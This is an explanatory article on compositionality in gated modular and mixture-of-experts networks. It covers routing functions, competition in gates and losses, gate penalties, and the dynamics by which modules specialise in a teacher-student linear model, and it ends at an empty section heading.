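# Compositionality in gated modular networks: several active gates, specialisation and the reuse of modules

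## Modules, gates and overlapping tasks

A gated modular network is a neural network with several separate blocks of weights, called modules, and numbers, called gates, that determine how much each module contributes to the output. Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed an early version in 1991, the mixture of experts, along with training losses that determine how strongly its modules compete. Layers of this type are now standard in large language models. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) that all the top-ten models with disclosed architectures used them at the time of writing. In these models the modules are called experts, and a learned function, the router, computes the gates for each token (a word or a piece of one). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 896 routed experts in a layer. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), its router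 scores all of them, opens the gates of the 16 with the highest corrected scores and rescales those gates. Two further experts process every token.

Language models use this design mainly because leaving 880 experts closed saves a great deal of computation. Researchers also hoped that each module would learn one skill, so that a network could handle a new task by opening existing modules in a new combination. Whether training produces such modules depends a good deal on how many gates are open at the same time.

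### The gated sum

In the simplest version every module is a single matrix. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, write the output as

y = Σₚ cₚ Wₚ x, with p running from 1 to P.

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. Wₚ is the weight matrix of module p, which turns x into a candidate output Wₚx. The gate cₚ is a single number that scales that candidate, P is the number of modules, and y is the sum of the scaled candidates. When cₚ is zero, module p adds nothing to the sum, and training leaves Wₚ unchanged because gradient descent changes Wₚ in proportion to cₚ.

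Language models also use a gated sum, but with different modules and gates. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the layer's output is y = Σᵢ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), taken over the k experts with the highest scores, where h is the model's internal representation of a token, Eᵢ is a small nonlinear network and gᵢ(h) is the gate that the router computes from h. The linear network of Sandbrink and colleagues has no router. Its gates are free parameters that gradient descent adjusts together with the weights, so a gate keeps its value from one input to the next until gradient descent changes it in response to errors.

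In the equation, doubling Wₚ and halving cₚ leaves the output unchanged, so a gate's size means little unless something fixes the overall scale. A common remedy is to make the gates sum to one.

### One winner, the top k, or a weighted combination

Take three modules and an input for which W₁x = (8, 0), W₂x = (0, 8) and W₃x = (10, 10). Suppose the router gives the modules shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. What the network then outputs depends on the rule that turns shares into gates:

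| Rule | Gates c₁, c₂, c₃ | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all (top-1) | 1, 0, 0 | (8, 0) |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | (5, 3) |
| Weighted combination of all three | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | (6, 4.4) |

The top-2 rule keeps the two largest shares, 0.5 and 0.3, and divides each by their total, 0.8. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives a single formula that covers the whole table. With one active expert, the formula gives winner-take-all routing, and with all experts active, it gives the dense mixture.

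Weighted combinations can be less restricted than this, because the gates in a gated sum need not add up to one. Gates of 1, 1 and 0 produce (8, 8), the sum of the first two modules' outputs. A normalised router that opens the same two modules equally produces only their average, (4, 4), so larger weights have to supply the missing factor of two.

Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, point out that soft routing, which keeps every module in the sum, suits ordinary gradient descent but wastes computation. Hard routing uses only a subset of the modules, which saves computation and favours specialisation, but its training requires approximations because a discrete choice between modules has no useful gradient. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, objected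 that soft mixtures reduce the sharing between tasks without ending it, so one task's updates can still cancel another's. Their own hard-routed networks suffered from module collapse, in which a module that is slightly better at the start attracts more inputs, improves through the extra training, and ends up being chosen for nearly every input.

### Teachers with known parts

A network can predict well without having found the right components. Suppose matrix A solves one task and matrix B solves another. A network with two modules can store A in one and B in the other, and open one gate per task. It can also store A + B and A − B. Gates of ½ and ½ then give A, and gates of ½ and −½ give B. Neither network makes errors, but only the first has a module for each task. Sandbrink and colleagues point out that, more generally, almost any two distinct modules will work if the gates can take any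 value, which is one reason they penalise negative gates.

To tell such solutions apart, researchers use the teacher-student method. A known network, the teacher, generates the correct outputs for random inputs, and a second network, the student, trains only on those inputs and outputs. Because the researchers chose the teacher's weights, they can check what each module of the student has learned. Sandbrink and colleagues give every task its own teacher matrix and present the tasks in blocks, without signalling which task is running. They then compare each module with each teacher by taking the cosine of the angle between corresponding rows and averaging the results. A module that matches teacher A scores 1 against A and, if the teachers are at right angles, 0 against B. The blend A + B scores about 0.71 against both if A and B are also equally large. In this setting, specialisation is the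 degree to which each module implements one component of the tasks rather than a blend of several.

Outside such toy cases, predicting well can be much easier than recovering the parts. Nguyen and colleagues analyse mixtures with Gaussian noise and a known number of experts. With n observations, their bound on the error in the predicted distribution shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), however similar the experts are. Their bound on the error in the individual experts is larger by a factor of Δ^−(2K−2), where K is the number of active experts and Δ is the smallest average difference between the outputs of any two experts. At Δ = 0.1, the factor is 100 for two active experts and 10,000 for three. With one active expert it is always 1, so similarity between experts doesn't matter. Intuitively, when two similar experts are active together, an error in one can offset an error in the other.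 These are upper bounds, and nobody has yet shown that the true errors grow that fast. With top-1 routing, the guarantee also covers each expert only on the inputs where the router selects it.

### How much two tasks overlap

Tasks in practice tend to share structure, and the teacher-student setting gives a simple measure of how much. Treat each teacher matrix as one long list of numbers. Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the total obtained by multiplying matching entries of A and B and adding up the products, and ‖A‖ for the length of A, the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. The cosine similarity of two tasks is then

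cos(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

The overlap between two mappings is 1 when they are the same up to a positive scale and 0 when they are orthogonal. Random teachers are close to orthogonal when the input has many dimensions. Most of the theory assumes orthogonality because it makes the equations tractable.

Tasks with a common ingredient break that assumption. Let A, B and C be orthogonal teachers of equal length r, and consider the tasks A + B and A + C. Their product expands to ⟨A, A⟩ + ⟨A, C⟩ + ⟨B, A⟩ + ⟨B, C⟩. The last three terms are zero, which leaves r². Each task has length √2 · r, by Pythagoras, so

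cos(A + B, A + C) = r² / (√2 r · √2 r) = 1/2.

The similarity between two tasks measures how much they overlap but doesn't identify the part they share. In three or more dimensions, two tasks with similarity 1/2 can be split into a shared part and two private parts in many ways. If the two tasks are A + B and A + C, a third task, B + C, removes this ambiguity, because adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 2A. So the components may be recoverable from a set of overlapping tasks even when no single pair is enough to identify them.

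### Separate, specialised, selected, reused

Discussions of modular networks often run together four different properties. A network can have any of the weaker ones without the stronger.

A modular architecture specifies only how a network is wired. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how much this wiring alone makes modules specialise. They joined two small recurrent networks of 25 neurons each, gave each its own handwritten digit to recognise, and varied the share of possible connections between them that were present. The task required the networks to exchange little more than one bit. Even so, the modules specialised only weakly when they were separated enough to count as very modular, and specialisation rose sharply only when there were almost no connections between them. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring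 Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, likewise treat distinct roles as something that has to emerge in training and that an architecture cannot impose.

Competition is one possible source of the further pressure that modules need to specialise. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer of an image classifier into modules and keeps only the most strongly responding module active for each image. An added routing loss spreads the images across modules. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, although the routing loss never used the class labels. Modules also developed class preferences when all of them stayed active during training, but they were co-adapted, so each produced useful output only together with the others.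 Such modules are poor candidates for use in new combinations, even though each is specialised in what it responds to.

Selection means that the router opens the same module in several tasks. This is easy to count in a language model, but the count is easy to over-interpret, because two domains can use different neurons within the same expert. Ye and colleagues describe single experts as polysemantic, meaning that they activate for unrelated concepts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined the experts of six models and identified, for each domain, the 6.25% of neurons in a layer that contributed most. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%, against roughly 6% by chance. Some of the difference between same-domain and cross-domain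 sharing arises because different domains open different experts, but it persists after a correction for how often each expert is used.

A specialised expert can also be mistaken for a generalist. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes routing specialisation, which concerns the tokens an expert receives, from functional specialisation, which concerns the tokens it makes more likely in the output. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, may receive tokens from every subject and so look like a generalist, even though it performs one narrow operation.

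That expert would be a case of reuse, the strongest of the four properties, in which one module performs the same operation wherever a task calls for it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested for this directly. They trained ordinary networks, with no built-in modules, to add two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, and then searched for the smallest set of weights that could handle each pair. If a network had learned addition only once, deleting the weights for the first pair should have ruined its accuracy on the second. In a feedforward network, the deletion cut accuracy on the first pair to 20% but left the second at 94%. In a recurrent network the figures were 2% and 100%, so both networks had learned the same operation twice. These networks were small, and the result does not automatically carry over to large ones with routers, but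 the same method applies there: researchers can remove the supposedly shared part and see which tasks suffer. Csordás and colleagues also distinguish reuse from composition, since a network may apply one module repeatedly without ever combining it with others.

### New combinations, at once or after refitting

Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of components that appeared in training only in other combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) divides the problem into identification, which is whether training recovered the reusable modules, and composition, which is whether the recovered modules work together in arrangements that were not in training. A network can fail at either stage.

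There are also two standards for success. Under the stricter one, the network must solve the new combination with no further training. SQOOP, a benchmark that Willems and colleagues use, tests for this. A typical question asks whether one object in a picture stands in a certain spatial relation to another, with 36 possible objects and four possible relations. In training, each first object is paired with only a few second objects, and the test uses the remaining pairs. Ruder and colleagues give a practical example from language processing. No annotated data existed for parsing sentences in Guaraní, but engineers could train a Guaraní module and a parsing module separately and then combine them.

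The weaker demand is quick adaptation. Sandbrink and colleagues trained a three-module network on teachers A, B and C, then switched to A + B, A + C and B + C and let training continue. The network adapted much faster than a comparison network without constraints on its gates, by closing the unneeded gate and weighting the other two evenly. With 20 inputs and 6 outputs, the three modules hold 360 weights between them, so refitting three gates is a far smaller search than relearning the weights. The network still has to search because its input doesn't indicate which task is running. However good its modules were, it could not have solved A + B before seeing some errors. A router that receives a description of the task might solve it without seeing errors first.

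Suppose a three-module network trains on the same three sums, A + B, A + C and B + C, from the start, under winner-take-all routing. Only one gate opens per task, so the network can reach zero error only by storing each sum whole in its own module. It then has no module for A, B or C. If the next task is A alone, the network needs gates of ½, ½ and −½, which neither a winner-take-all rule nor any non-negative gate can supply. A network that had stored the three components would need to open only one gate for A, but to learn them from the sums it must have had two gates open together. Opening gates together brings back a problem that competition was meant to prevent, because modules that train together can blend and come to depend on one another, which makes the components harder to recover. Sandbrink and colleagues report that constraints on the gates can create competition and still allow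 several to be open at once. The question is how far this holds, and when gates can compete enough for modules to specialise while staying open enough for those modules to combine.

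## How gates compete without forcing one winner

Competition among modules can come from the training loss, the function that sets the gates, or a penalty on the gates. In the original mixture of experts, introduced in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), it came from the loss. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues wanted each expert to handle its own subset of the training cases, so that learning one kind of case would not disturb what the network had learned about another. An earlier system had compared the target with a blend of the experts' outputs, which tends to spread each case over many experts.

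### Cooperation and competition in the loss

Let d be the desired output for one input, oₚ the output of expert p, and cₚ its gate. The gates sum to one, and the blended output is y = Σₚ cₚ oₚ. The 1991 paper discusses three errors. Gradient descent changes each expert's output in the direction shown in the last column.

| Error | Formula | Step for expert p |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | ‖d − y‖² | 2cₚ(d − y) |
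| Separate | Σₚ cₚ ‖d − oₚ‖² | 2cₚ(d − oₚ) |
| Likelihood | −log Σₚ cₚ exp(−½‖d − oₚ‖²) | hₚ(d − oₚ) |

The separate error is the average error of a network that picks one expert at random, using the gates as probabilities. The likelihood error equals, up to a constant, the negative log probability of the target if the network picks an expert in this way and adds Gaussian noise to its output. The weight hₚ is expert p's share of that probability. It equals cₚ exp(−½‖d − oₚ‖²) divided by the sum of this expression over all experts.

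Under the blended error, every expert's step contains the same term, d − y, which depends on all the experts. For example, if the target is (1, 1) and two experts with gates of ½ output (2, 0) and (0, 2), the blend is exactly right and neither expert changes. If the first expert's output then drifts to (3, 0), the blend becomes (1.5, 1), and the second expert's first coordinate starts to fall below zero to offset the first expert's error. Modules come to depend on one another in this way, and Jacobs and colleagues describe such experts as cooperating.

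The other two errors compare each expert with the whole target. The second expert's difference from the target is (1, −1) wherever the first expert drifts, although the gates, and in the likelihood error the weights hₚ, still link the two indirectly. However, the original pair of outputs, (2, 0) and (0, 2), is no longer a solution. Its separate error is 2, and gradient descent moves both experts towards (1, 1), so each ends up producing the entire sum. Expanding the squares shows why:

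separate error = blended error + Σₚ cₚ ‖oₚ − y‖².

The extra term penalises disagreement among the experts whose gates are open. The separate error can therefore reach zero only if each of these experts produces the whole target by itself, which prevents them from dividing the work on a single input.

Under the separate error, an expert's gate grows when the expert's error is below the gate-weighted average and shrinks when it is above, and training tends to settle on one expert per case. Under the blended error, a gate grows when oₚ − y points in roughly the same direction as the remaining error d − y. An expert can therefore gain weight even when its output is far from the target, as long as it moves the blend toward the target.

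Jacobs and colleagues preferred the likelihood error because it favours the better expert from the start. Suppose two experts with equal gates miss the target by distances of 2 and 3. Under the separate error, the worse expert takes a step 1.5 times as large as the other's. Under the likelihood error, the better expert has a weight of 0.92 and takes a step about eight times as large as the other's.

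They tested this version on four vowels spoken by 75 people. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. All the systems classified 90% of the test cases correctly. In every run, all but two or three experts had gates of practically zero for every case. A few experts are enough for vowels because each case belongs to one region of the data and one expert can handle it, which is not true of tasks that are sums of components.

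### What a single winner cannot express

Let A and B be two components of length one with ⟨A, B⟩ = 0, each stored in its own module, and let the target be A + B. Its squared size is 2. A network that opens only module A, with any gate c, leaves an error of

‖A + B − cA‖² = (1 − c)² + 1.

The best choice is c = 1, and the remaining error is 1, half the squared size of the target. Opening only B does no better. For a sum of m such components, the best single module leaves a fraction (m − 1)/m unexplained, which is two-thirds for three components and 90% for ten.

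Winner-take-all routing can avoid the error by giving each sum its own module, but the number of modules then grows quickly. With n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so a hundred components give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If several gates can open at once, n modules are enough for all these sums. Giving each sum its own module also prevents the modules from sharing what they learn. The gate of the A + B module is closed while the network trains on A + C, so that module doesn't benefit from the further training on A.

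Top-k routing lets Kimi K3 choose among roughly 7 × 10³³ sets of 16 experts in each layer, but the routing rule does not ensure that a given set computes anything useful.

### From scores to gates

A router usually produces a score aₚ for each module, and a function then turns the scores into gates. That function determines which combinations of gates are possible and whether opening one gate closes another.

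| Gate function | Rule | Effect of raising one score on the other gates | Gates of 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | exp(aₚ), divided by the total over all modules | Lowers all of them | Impossible, since the gates add up to 1 |
| Top-1 | Keep the largest gate, close the rest | Can close the previous winner | Impossible |
| Top-k after softmax | Keep the k largest gates, close the rest | Lowers the others and can close one | Two gates can open, but their total is at most 1 |
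| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(−aₚ)) | None | Possible to any desired accuracy |
| ReLU | aₚ if positive, otherwise 0 | None | Possible exactly |

Softmax keeps every gate above zero, so several modules can be active at once, but the gates must sum to one, which limits the outputs they can produce. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, point out that with fixed experts the best possible output is the weighted average of expert outputs closest to the target. For modules A and B and the target A + B, that average is (A + B)/2, which leaves a squared error equal to a quarter of the target's squared size. Storing 2A and 2B in the modules removes this error, but the task A alone then needs a gate of ½ on the first module. To absorb the other half of the total, the network needs a spare module with zero output, or some other module that happens to cancel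 the excess.

Language models usually add a top-k step after the softmax, as in the standard layer that *RouterInterp* (2026) describes. Experts compete to be among the k that open. Those that open together cooperate in the 1991 sense, because the training loss reaches them only through their gated sum. A sum is a natural choice if the experts are treated as groups of units from one ordinary two-layer network, as in *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (2023), because that network's full output is the sum over all the groups. Top-k routing approximates this output by leaving most of the groups out.

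Selection makes training less smooth. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) gives an example with two experts and top-1 routing. A tiny change in the router moves the softmax values from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), and the gates jump from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51). The output can change abruptly, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect the change. *SoftMoE* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no choice with a continuous function of how far each score lies above a threshold computed from the scores.

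### Does softmax pick a winner anyway?

Training can leave only one gate open even when the gate function permits several. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simple model in which gradient descent adjusts a set of vectors and the softmax weights that combine them. They were studying attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different tokens, but the model is also a gated sum whose modules have constant outputs. A vector that serves the target better than the weighted average gains weight, and a vector with more weight learns faster, so an early lead grows. With the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, they prove that one weight tends to 1 and all the others to 0, even though many solutions with evenly spread weights exist.

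The result depends on the loss. With squared error the gradient fades sooner, so the weights separate only partly. In a related result, Xu and colleagues prove that every gate settles above zero under squared error when the experts have freely trainable outputs and one common target. A gate can still stay close to zero for a long time, because softmax gates respond weakly when they are small. With two experts and a steady advantage for the suppressed one, the recovery time is inversely proportional to the gate's starting value, so a gate that starts at 0.001 needs about ten times as long as one that starts at 0.01.

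These results suggest that softmax may not reliably keep several modules active at once, particularly in language models, which train with cross-entropy, the many-class version of the logistic loss. But both analyses use a fixed target, which a single good vector can meet. The models therefore contain no tasks that need different combinations of modules, and so no pressure to keep several modules open.

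### Gates that open independently

Varre and colleagues did not see the same concentration with sigmoid or ReLU weights. They attribute the difference to a term in the softmax gradient that compares each vector with the weighted average of all the vectors. Sigmoid and ReLU have no such term, because each gate depends only on its own score.

Some evidence suggests that this independence helps when many experts are active. *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating* (2024) analyses regression problems in which a sigmoid-gated mixture generates the data, and concludes that sigmoid gates need fewer samples than softmax gates to recover the experts. *Finedeep* (2025) compares the two gates in a language model that keeps all its experts active. Sigmoid gates improved text prediction and benchmark results, which the paper attributes to the absence of competition. That explanation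 is plausible, but sigmoid gate values can also sum to more than one, so switching from softmax to sigmoid changes the scale of the output as well as the competition.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the company DeepSeek, computes sigmoid gates and then divides them by their total, so the gates compete again. *On DeepSeekMoE* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2025) compares this normalised sigmoid with softmax in theory, for models with more experts than the process that generated the data. In the worst softmax case analysed, three fitted linear experts share the job of one true expert. The bound on the error then shrinks as n^(−1/12) with n observations, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data. If the gates of the duplicated experts vary with the input, the bound for the normalised sigmoid shrinks as n^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as much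 data. The normalised sigmoid has no clear advantage when those gates are constant.

The faster rate is of limited help in finding the true components, because it describes how quickly the estimates approach the experts of the best-fitting oversized model, which need not be the experts that generated the data. The analysis also uses a likelihood in which each output comes from one expert, as the 1991 likelihood error does, so it does not directly cover experts whose outputs are summed.

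Unlike sigmoid gates, ReLU gates can close completely, which saves computation. Wang and colleagues replaced softmax and top-k with ReLU in language models and controlled the number of open gates with a penalty proportional to the gates' total output. The method multiplies the penalty's strength by 1.2 when too many gates are open and divides it by 1.2 when too few are. Each token can therefore open a different number of experts, while the average stays near a chosen k. Rare tokens tended to open more experts than common ones.

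A ReLU model with eight experts, of which one was open on average, had a mean accuracy of 40.0% on seven benchmarks, against 39.7% for the best top-k method. The difference is small, but the ReLU models also had lower validation loss than top-k models at every size Wang and colleagues tried, from 182 million to 978 million active parameters, and with 4 to 128 experts. Their experts also specialised more by subject, though the evidence covers only which tokens were routed to them. More than half of the tokens from scientific papers, code and technical forums went to one expert in a middle layer, whereas most top-k experts received similar shares from every domain.

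When an independent ReLU gate outputs zero, it passes no gradient back to its score, so an expert that is closed for every input cannot reopen through its own gate. Some experts in the ReLU models stayed inactive until Wang and colleagues made the penalty heavier for more active experts and lighter for less active ones.

### Soft penalties on the gates

Sandbrink and colleagues train on the blended error, which lets modules cooperate by supplying different parts of the output, and they add two penalties that make the gates compete. These penalties are milder than those Jacobs and colleagues had mentioned as a possible source of competition, which favoured a single active expert.

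The nonnegativity penalty is Σₚ max(0, −cₚ). It is zero for positive gates and grows in proportion to the size of any negative one. The norm penalty is

½(‖c‖ − 1)²,

where ‖c‖ is either the L1 norm, the sum of the gates' absolute values, or the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. For gates of 1, 1 and 0, the L1 norm is 2 and the penalty is ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5. The L2 norm is √2 ≈ 1.414, and the penalty is ½(0.414)² ≈ 0.086. The table gives the cost of several settings before any weighting.

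| Gates | Nonnegativity | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.043 |
| 1/√2, 1/√2, 0 | 0 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.086 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.268 |
| ½, ½, −½ | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.009 |

Each penalty has a coefficient that sets its strength. In the experiment where Sandbrink and colleagues switched from single teachers to sums such as A + B, the L1 penalty had a coefficient of 1.25, so gates of 1, 1 and 0 gave a penalty of 0.625.

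The main difference from softmax is that training can accept a larger penalty if the task loss falls by more. Suppose the modules hold A and B, both of length one, their weights are fixed, and the target is A + B. Let the task loss be half the squared error and the coefficient on the L1 penalty be 1. Gates of 1 and 1 give no task loss and a penalty of 0.5. Gates of ½ and ½ give a task loss of 0.25 and no penalty. The total is lowest, at about 0.17, with gates of ⅔ and ⅔. If the weights can also change, the modules can grow to 2A and 2B, and gates of ½ and ½ then give neither task loss nor penalty. The task A alone then needs gates of ½ and 0, which softmax cannot produce without a spare module. The L1 penalty allows these gates, with a penalty of 0.125.

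The norm penalty is smallest at a norm of one, not zero, so it gives the gates a definite scale, which the gated sum alone lacks. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, note that their own penalty would drive all the gates towards zero if its coefficient were fixed, so they keep adjusting it.

### Why L2 when many gates must open

The L1 and L2 penalties affect small gates differently. When the norm is too large, the L1 penalty pushes every positive gate down with the same force, ‖c‖ − 1. A gate of 0.05 receives the same push as a gate of 0.9, so it soon reaches zero, which encourages sparsity. The L2 penalty pushes each gate in proportion to its size, so small gates shrink without closing.

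Sandbrink and colleagues therefore use L1 in most of their experiments, where one gate per task is enough, and L2 where many gates may have to open. In one L2 experiment, the new tasks took some rows of their matrix from one teacher and some from another. The network had a separate gate for each row of each module, 18 in all, and at least six had to be open at once to produce the six outputs. With six gates at 1, the penalty is 12.5 under L1 but only about 1.05 under L2. The network could reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking the gates and enlarging the weights, but the pressure towards sparsity would remain, and they judged that this would restrict what the network could express. They report that both versions work across many settings.

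Neither the L1 nor the L2 penalty forces the modules to specialise. Suppose both modules of a two-module network hold the current teacher A. Gates of ½ and ½ then produce A exactly and incur no L1 penalty. Similarly, if each module holds A/√2, gates of 1/√2 produce A with no L2 penalty. When the task changes to B, gradient descent can overwrite both modules without changing the gates, and the total loss returns to zero even though neither module has kept A.

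The penalties make it easy for equal gates to become unequal. If the task error raises one of two gates from 0.5 to 0.6, the L1 norm becomes 1.1 and the penalty pushes both gates down. The task error can keep the first gate high while the other falls. The first module then gets a larger share of the next weight update, so a small difference between the modules can grow. Whether it grows depends on how quickly the gates change relative to the weights and on how long each task lasts.

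## How gates and modules specialise together

Sandbrink and colleagues trained networks in which such a small difference grows until each module specialises in one task, although nothing in the set-up assigns modules to tasks. They call a network with fast, penalised gates the Neural Task Abstractions (NTA) model, because its pattern of open gates comes to represent the current task.

### Learning from unlabelled blocks

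In the basic version, a network with two modules learns from two teachers, A and B, which take turns generating the targets, one block at a time. The blocks have no task labels, so the only sign of a switch is a larger error.

The weights and gates are trained on the same penalised loss but at different speeds, set by the time constants τw for the weights and τc for the gates. A time constant is the inverse of a learning rate, so a smaller one means faster learning. The weights start at random values close to zero and both gates start at ½, so at first neither module is more than slightly better than the other at either task.

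### Two numbers for each module

In the main experiment the network has 20 inputs and 10 outputs, so each module has 200 weights. Sandbrink and colleagues show that a much smaller system reproduces how these weights change during training. For any one output, teacher A has a row of 20 weights, and teacher B has another row at right angles to it. A module's row for that output is a times A's row, plus b times B's row, plus a remainder that neither teacher uses. Training shrinks the remainder exponentially, which leaves the pair w = (a, b). This pair is (1, 0) for a module that has learned A and (0, 1) for one that has learned B.

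The network's output also becomes a pair, c₁w₁ + c₂w₂. The target is (1, 0) in an A block and (0, 1) in a B block. Let ε = (u, v) be the target minus the output, so that u is the error along A and v the error along B. Gradient descent then gives, for module p,

τw dwₚ/dt = cₚ ε

τc dcₚ/dt = aₚu + bₚv − gₚ,

where gₚ is the slope of the penalties with respect to that module's gate. The reduction is exact when the inputs are uncorrelated, the learning steps are tiny and each gradient averages over many samples.

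In the first equation, a module moves in the direction of the error at a speed that depends on its gate. In the second, a gate rises when its module points in the direction of the error and falls when the module points the other way. How fast the gate changes also depends on the size of the module's weights. Early in training those weights are close to zero, so the gates hardly change.

In a large task, gates learn faster than weights even without separate time constants, because each gate adds up contributions from all the rows of its module, while the weights in a row respond only to the error in that row. Sandbrink and colleagues note that a sufficiently high-dimensional task makes the separate time constants unnecessary.

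### The feedback loop

Suppose a block of A has just ended and a block of B has begun. The network still produces A, so the error is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The table compares a network whose modules have specialised with one whose modules both hold A. It shows only the push from the task error, before division by the time constants.

| | Specialised | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| Modules w₁, w₂ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 0) |
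| Gates c₁, c₂ | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Push on the gates | −1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Push on the weights | (−1, 1), (0, 0) | (−½, ½), (−½, ½) |

In the specialised network, the error closes the first gate and opens the second. The first module also starts to drift towards B because its gate is still open. But with the time constants of the main experiment, the gates initially change about 43 times as fast as the first module's weights, so the first gate closes before the module drifts far. The second module already holds B and needs no change.

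In the unspecialised network, both gates receive the same update, so no difference develops between them. The modules' weights therefore have to change to produce B, and this makes both modules lose A.

To follow the feedback between the two layers, Sandbrink and colleagues track two differences:

w̄ = ½[(a₁ − a₂) + (b₂ − b₁)] and c̄ = c₁ − c₂.

The first measures how specialised the weights are. It is 1 when module 1 holds only A and module 2 only B, and 0 when the modules are identical. The second measures how far apart the gates are, from 1 when only gate 1 is open to −1 when only gate 2 is open. Subtracting the equations for the two modules gives

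τc dc̄/dt = (a₁ − a₂)u − (b₂ − b₁)v

τw dw̄/dt = ½ c̄(u − v).

The L1 penalty cancels out of the first of these, because it pushes two positive gates equally hard.

While the network is learning A, u is positive and v is usually negative. If module 1 holds more of A and module 2 more of B, both terms on the right of the first equation raise c̄, and do so faster the more the modules differ. Once c̄ is positive, w̄ rises, by the second equation. In a B block, u − v is negative and c̄ soon becomes negative too, so their product is still positive and w̄ rises again. Specialisation of the weights and separation of the gates therefore reinforce each other during both tasks.

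### Flexible and forgetful networks

The main experiment ran for 20 blocks of one time unit each, and its results are averages over 10 random seeds. The time constants were 0.03 for the gates and 1.3 for the weights. A comparison network used 1.3 for both and had no penalties on its gates.

In the early blocks, both networks reached a low error only towards the end of each block, and they did so by overwriting what they had learned before. After every switch, both modules turned towards the active teacher, while the gates mostly drifted. Sandbrink and colleagues call this the forgetful regime, and the comparison network never left it. In the NTA network, each module gradually settled on a different teacher. In this flexible regime, switches changed mainly the gates, and the network took less and less time to reduce its error after each one.

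People who practise two alternating tasks become faster at switching between them, and Sandbrink and colleagues found the same trend in the NTA network. A forgetful network instead became slower at switching as training went on. The basic pattern also held in a noisier test, where each update used a single sample instead of the main experiment's batches of 200.

The comparison network differs from the NTA network in both its penalties and the learning speed of its gates, so the main experiment cannot separate their effects. Two further sets of runs varied the length of the blocks, one together with the gates' learning rate and the other together with the strength of the penalties. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude from these runs that specialisation needs suitable penalties, faster learning in the gates and sufficiently long blocks.

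The experiments show that a network with penalised gates specialises where an unconstrained one does not. They did not include a winner-take-all or top-k router, so they do not show whether the network with penalised gates specialises better than one with hard routing. Because only one teacher is active at a time, a winner-take-all rule could in principle also solve both tasks, with one module for each.

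### What a switch costs the weights

During the switch from A to B, c̄ goes from 1 to −1. The first gate is still larger at the start, so the first module receives most of the update towards B and w̄ falls. Once the second gate is larger, the second module receives most of the update and w̄ recovers.

Sandbrink and colleagues calculate the size of this dip under a symmetry condition, a₁ − a₂ = b₂ − b₁. In words, module 1's lead over module 2 on A must equal module 2's lead over module 1 on B. Both leads are then equal to w̄, and the two equations become

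τc dc̄/dt = w̄(u − v) and τw dw̄/dt = ½ c̄(u − v).

Dividing one by the other removes both the error and the time, and leaves τc c̄ dc̄ = 2τw w̄ dw̄. It follows that 2τw w̄² − τc c̄² stays constant. For a network that starts fully specialised, with w̄ = c̄ = 1, this gives

w̄ = √(1 − (τc / 2τw)(1 − c̄²)).

The modules' specialisation, w̄, is lowest when the gates cross, at c̄ = 0. With time constants of 0.03 and 1.3, w̄ is then √(1 − 0.0115) ≈ 0.994, so the modules lose almost none of their specialisation during the switch. With equal time constants, it is √½ ≈ 0.707. The value of 0.707 does not apply to the comparison network in the main experiment, which never became specialised enough to start from w̄ = 1.

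The symmetry holds approximately once a network has specialised. It persists as long as the errors along A and B are equal and opposite, or if the L1 penalty is very strong. In simulations of the reduced system with gate time constants from 0.1 to 1, the path of w̄ and c̄ matched the formula closely, although the network followed only part of the predicted path. Part of the learning after a switch moves both modules towards the new teacher together, which doesn't change w̄. If both modules gain 0.1 of B, b₂ − b₁ stays the same. A value of 0.994 therefore means that the difference between the modules has been preserved, but each module may have changed more than this value suggests.

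The formula also cannot explain how the specialisation arose. Since 2τw w̄² − τc c̄² is constant, w̄ has the same value every time the gates cross, however many switches the network goes through. An explanation of how specialisation grows has to start from modules that are nearly alike.

### Why longer blocks help

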